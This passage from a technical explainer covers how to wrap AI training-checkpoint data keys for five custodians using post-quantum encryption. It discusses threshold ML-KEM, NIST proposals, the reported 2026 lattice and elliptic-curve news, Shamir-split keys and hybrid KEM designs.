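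A larger modulus makes the errors smaller relative to it, which makes the equations easier to solve. To compensate, the key has to grow roughly in proportion, from 1,024 numbers to about 8,000. A wrapped data key would take about 92 kB instead of 1.6 kB. That would be a serious burden for a web server, but 2,160 checkpoints would need only about 200 MB of wrapped keys.

In 2023, Boudgoust and Scholl reduced the noise by using the Rényi divergence to limit how much an attacker's chance of success can rise, instead of requiring that nobody can notice any difference. This measure works best when the attacker has to find a whole secret, so they first proved that an attacker cannot recover a random message, then used a hash of that message as the mask. The noise has to grow only with the square root of the number of errors it hides. For 2,160 checkpoints with 256 errors each, that is a factor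 of about 740, or ten bits instead of 80. The custodians must fix the number of answers in advance and replace the key when they reach that number.

Micciancio and Suhl later proved a stronger form of security, also with a small modulus, by drawing both the errors and the noise from bell-shaped distributions. Their parameters are close to those of FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme without a threshold. The extra noise is therefore practical for five custodians, but malformed ciphertexts are harder to deal with.

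### Why standard ML-KEM is awkward

ML-KEM is a key encapsulation mechanism (KEM), a public-key method for delivering a fresh symmetric key. The recipient does four things:

1. Decrypt the ciphertext to get a random 32-byte message.
2. Hash the message together with a hash of the public key, which gives the symmetric key and a seed.
3. Encrypt the message again, using the seed for all random choices.
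4. Compare the result with the ciphertext received. If they match, release the symmetric key. If not, release an unrelated random-looking value.

The last two steps protect the private key. In the example modulo 97, suppose an engineer submits the made-up ciphertext (1, 0, 31). Decryption computes 31 − 7 = 24, which rounds to 0. The ciphertext (1, 0, 32) gives 25, which rounds to 1. From these two results, the engineer can work out that the first number of the key is 7. Malformed lattice ciphertexts can therefore reveal the private key and so every checkpoint, whereas a disguised ElGamal ciphertext reveals one data key.

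If custodians share the private key, nobody may see the message before the comparison, so the custodians must compute the rounding, the hashes and the second encryption jointly on shares. Keccak, the hash function inside ML-KEM, performs 38,400 nonlinear bit operations each time it scrambles its internal state. At the highest security level, the custodians must run this scrambling step at least ten times on secret data, which takes more than 50 times as many nonlinear operations as one AES-256 block. With a protocol based on shares, the hashing alone needs at least 48 rounds of messages, or about five seconds if each round takes a tenth of a second. That delay is tolerable for an archive, but the custodians must all be online, and the software is complicated.

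The ML-KEM standard fixes the modulus at 3,329, which is too small for added noise to replace the joint computation. Decryption fails once the total error reaches a quarter of the modulus, and ML-KEM's own errors already take up much of that margin, so even Boudgoust and Scholl's ten extra bits do not fit.

The developer could have the training cluster sign every ciphertext, as with threshold RSA, so that custodians reject anything malformed without computing the hashes. But a thief who stole the signing key could then attack the private key itself. A better safeguard would be to include in each ciphertext a public proof that it is well formed, as TDH2 does. Lattice proofs of this kind exist but are much larger than TDH2's two extra numbers.

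### Five proposals at NIST

NIST lists several previews for post-quantum threshold decryption, including these five:

| Preview | Method | Team members | Does NIST specify the underlying scheme? | Possible patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amber | Lattice KEM | 4 | No | Yes |
| Adamas | Lattice encryption | 4 | No | None listed |
| Holocron | Public-key encryption through fully homomorphic encryption | 12 | Yes | Yes |
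| THQC | Decryption for HQC, a KEM based on error-correcting codes | 4 | Entered in both classes | None listed |
| Kea | Encryption from isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves | 31, for a set of three schemes | No | None listed |

All five are proposals, not standards. NIST will require an open-source implementation and an experimental evaluation report only with the full packages, so a developer cannot yet choose among the five proposals based on measured performance.

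Amber and Adamas don't have to match an existing standard, so their designers can choose a modulus with room for noise. Holocron's approach instead addresses compatibility with an existing standard. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data. In Boneh and colleagues' general construction, a server holds the private key only in encrypted form and uses it to run the whole decryption, including any checks. The custodians then jointly decrypt only the result. This requires much more computation from the server.

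HQC, which NIST chose in 2025 as a backup for ML-KEM, hides a message under flipped bits that an error-correcting code can repair. As in lattice schemes, the step that uses the private key is linear, but the error correction is not. The exact intermediate result would also reveal which bits were flipped. HQC also re-encrypts the decrypted message and compares the result with the original ciphertext. Isogeny-based schemes have no noise to leak, but custodians generally have to apply their shares one after another, because nobody knows how to combine results computed separately.

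### What changed in late 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. In a structured lattice, each row of multipliers determines others by a fixed rule, which makes keys much smaller. ML-KEM uses blocks of 256 rows, while FrodoKEM uses unstructured lattices, in which every row is independent.

Before the paper appeared, Aaronson wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that the structured problems behind ML-KEM could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, although he expected the quantum algorithm to be impractical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of experts who had seen the results two weeks earlier, explains in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the advantage appears only as the block size n grows. ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and raises its security by using more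 blocks.

For a fixed number of blocks, the running time is n^(O(log n)), where the O stands for an unknown constant multiplying log n. With n = 256, a constant of 1 would give 256⁸, or 2^64 steps, which would be alarming, but a constant of 16 would give 2^1024. CIRG estimates that the algorithm would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break ML-KEM's smallest version. The best earlier attacks need vastly fewer, though they are also far out of reach.

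*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises people who already use ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because a hurried change of keys is more likely to expose their data. But CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, and mentions separate, slightly faster non-quantum attacks on structured lattices. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself is "somewhat less confident in the math" behind ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA over the long run.

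Confidence in unstructured lattices rose at the same time. Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better attack on them, quantum or otherwise, and other results in the same collection strengthen their theoretical foundation. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a proof, but CIRG considers it meaningful. It is also consistent with Anthropic's July attack on the lattice signature candidate HAWK, which exploited a hidden symmetry to reduce the work needed to break HAWK's smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38.

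On December 2 the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data. The advisory asks operators to look for uses of elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, but still accepts 3,072-bit RSA for some purposes. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also notes that the NSA now permits the hybrids it used to discourage, apparently because they are the quickest option to deploy. On SMBlog, Bellovin also suspects a new attack on some curves.

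Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA, so the same list would have appeared without any new attack. His objection is good. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in deployed cryptography, but this did not settle the matter because the companies gave no methods and named no affected systems. They said that the weaknesses have nothing to do with the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. They plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

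*Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report that the labs had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If that is accurate, a wrapping key on a 256-bit curve is in danger even without quantum computers. TDH2 on such a curve would otherwise suit a new archive well, but it should not be the archive's only protection.

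### Five ML-KEM keys instead of one

The developer doesn't have to wait for threshold ML-KEM. Each custodian can create an ordinary ML-KEM key pair, and the cluster can split every data key before wrapping it:

1. The cluster splits the data key with Shamir's scheme into five shares, any three of which suffice.
2. For each custodian, it uses that custodian's public key to create a fresh AES-256 key.
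3. It encrypts the custodian's share under the fresh key with AES-GCM, and includes the checkpoint's label in the data that the tag covers.
4. It stores the five results beside the checkpoint and erases the shares and keys.

To open the checkpoint, three custodians each decrypt one share and encrypt it to the machine that will load the weights. They do no joint computation, and their private keys can stay offline during training. Each custodian runs all of standard ML-KEM, including the final comparison, so an attacker learns nothing by submitting malformed ciphertexts. If an engineer changes the label, the tag check fails.

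At ML-KEM's highest security level, the five encrypted shares take up about 8 kB per checkpoint, or 17 MB for all 2,160. The size grows with the number of custodians, which would matter with thousands of them but not with five.

The main disadvantage appears when custodians change. Custodians who share one private key can renew their shares without touching the wrapped data keys, but with five separate keys, each custodian has to decrypt and re-encrypt 2,160 shares. A thief who kept a copy of the old encrypted shares can still decrypt them with three old private keys, even if the keys were stolen years apart. The custodians should therefore destroy their old private keys once they have checked the new ciphertexts. For a group this small, these drawbacks seem acceptable in return for using a published standard instead of an untested threshold scheme.

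### Making an attacker break two schemes

CIRG recommends the highest security level that each application can support, hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations, and designs in which each scheme is easy to replace. SIKE, an isogeny-based candidate in NIST's competition, shows why hybrids matter. According to Anthropic's July post, researchers broke it completely in an hour on a laptop. Replacing RSA with SIKE alone would therefore have made a system less secure.

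A hybrid helps only if the attacker must break both schemes. Wrapping the same data key separately with ML-KEM and HQC makes it easier to steal, because breaking either scheme exposes the key. If each scheme has an independent 5% chance of failing over the archive's lifetime, a thief has a 9.75% chance of recovering the key, as with two outside keys for Vault.

The correct arrangement is to split the secret additively into two parts and encrypt each part with a different scheme. Someone who breaks only one scheme gets only a random number. With the same 5% risks, the thief's chance falls to 0.25%.

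The five-key method needs only one change, in step 2. The cluster runs two KEMs for each custodian and hashes the two resulting secrets, both ciphertexts and the label together to produce the AES-256 key. As long as one secret stays unknown, so does the AES key. Including the ciphertexts stops an engineer from combining half of one wrapped key with half of another, because the hash then gives a different key and the tag check fails. The custodian's device must recover and hash the secrets internally and never release either one separately.

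The choice of the second KEM determines which failures the archive can survive:

| Added to ML-KEM | Size for five custodians | What still protects the data key if ML-KEM fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 kB | Nothing |
| Elliptic curve P-384 | 9 kB | The curve, until someone breaks it or builds a large quantum computer |
| HQC, highest level | 80 kB | Error-correcting codes, also against quantum computers |
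| FrodoKEM, highest level | 116 kB | Unstructured lattices, unless the new attack extends to them |

On the internet, ML-KEM is usually combined with an elliptic curve, because every kilobyte slows a connection. A wrapped data key is stored beside a 2 TB file, so the developer has ample room for HQC, FrodoKEM or both. HQC is the more independent choice because it doesn't use lattices. FrodoKEM shares some of ML-KEM's mathematics, so their failures are less independent than the 0.25% estimate requires.

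How easily an encryption scheme can be replaced depends partly on hardware. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. A custodian's smart card or hardware security module should therefore accept new algorithms through signed updates, or be cheap enough to discard. The wrapped key should also be stored with a list of the schemes that protect it, so that software can still open it after the defaults change.

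Government deadlines for quantum-resistant encryption are a poor guide for an archive, because the date that matters for each wrapped data key is the day a thief first copies it. US national security agencies must buy quantum-resistant products from January 1, 2027, and an executive order moved the federal deadline for completing the change from 2035 to 2030, according to Otto. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that American and British cybersecurity authorities are aiming for the start of 2031. A cluster that saves one checkpoint an hour and keeps using an elliptic-curve wrapping key until 2030 would add about 8,760 vulnerable checkpoints a year.
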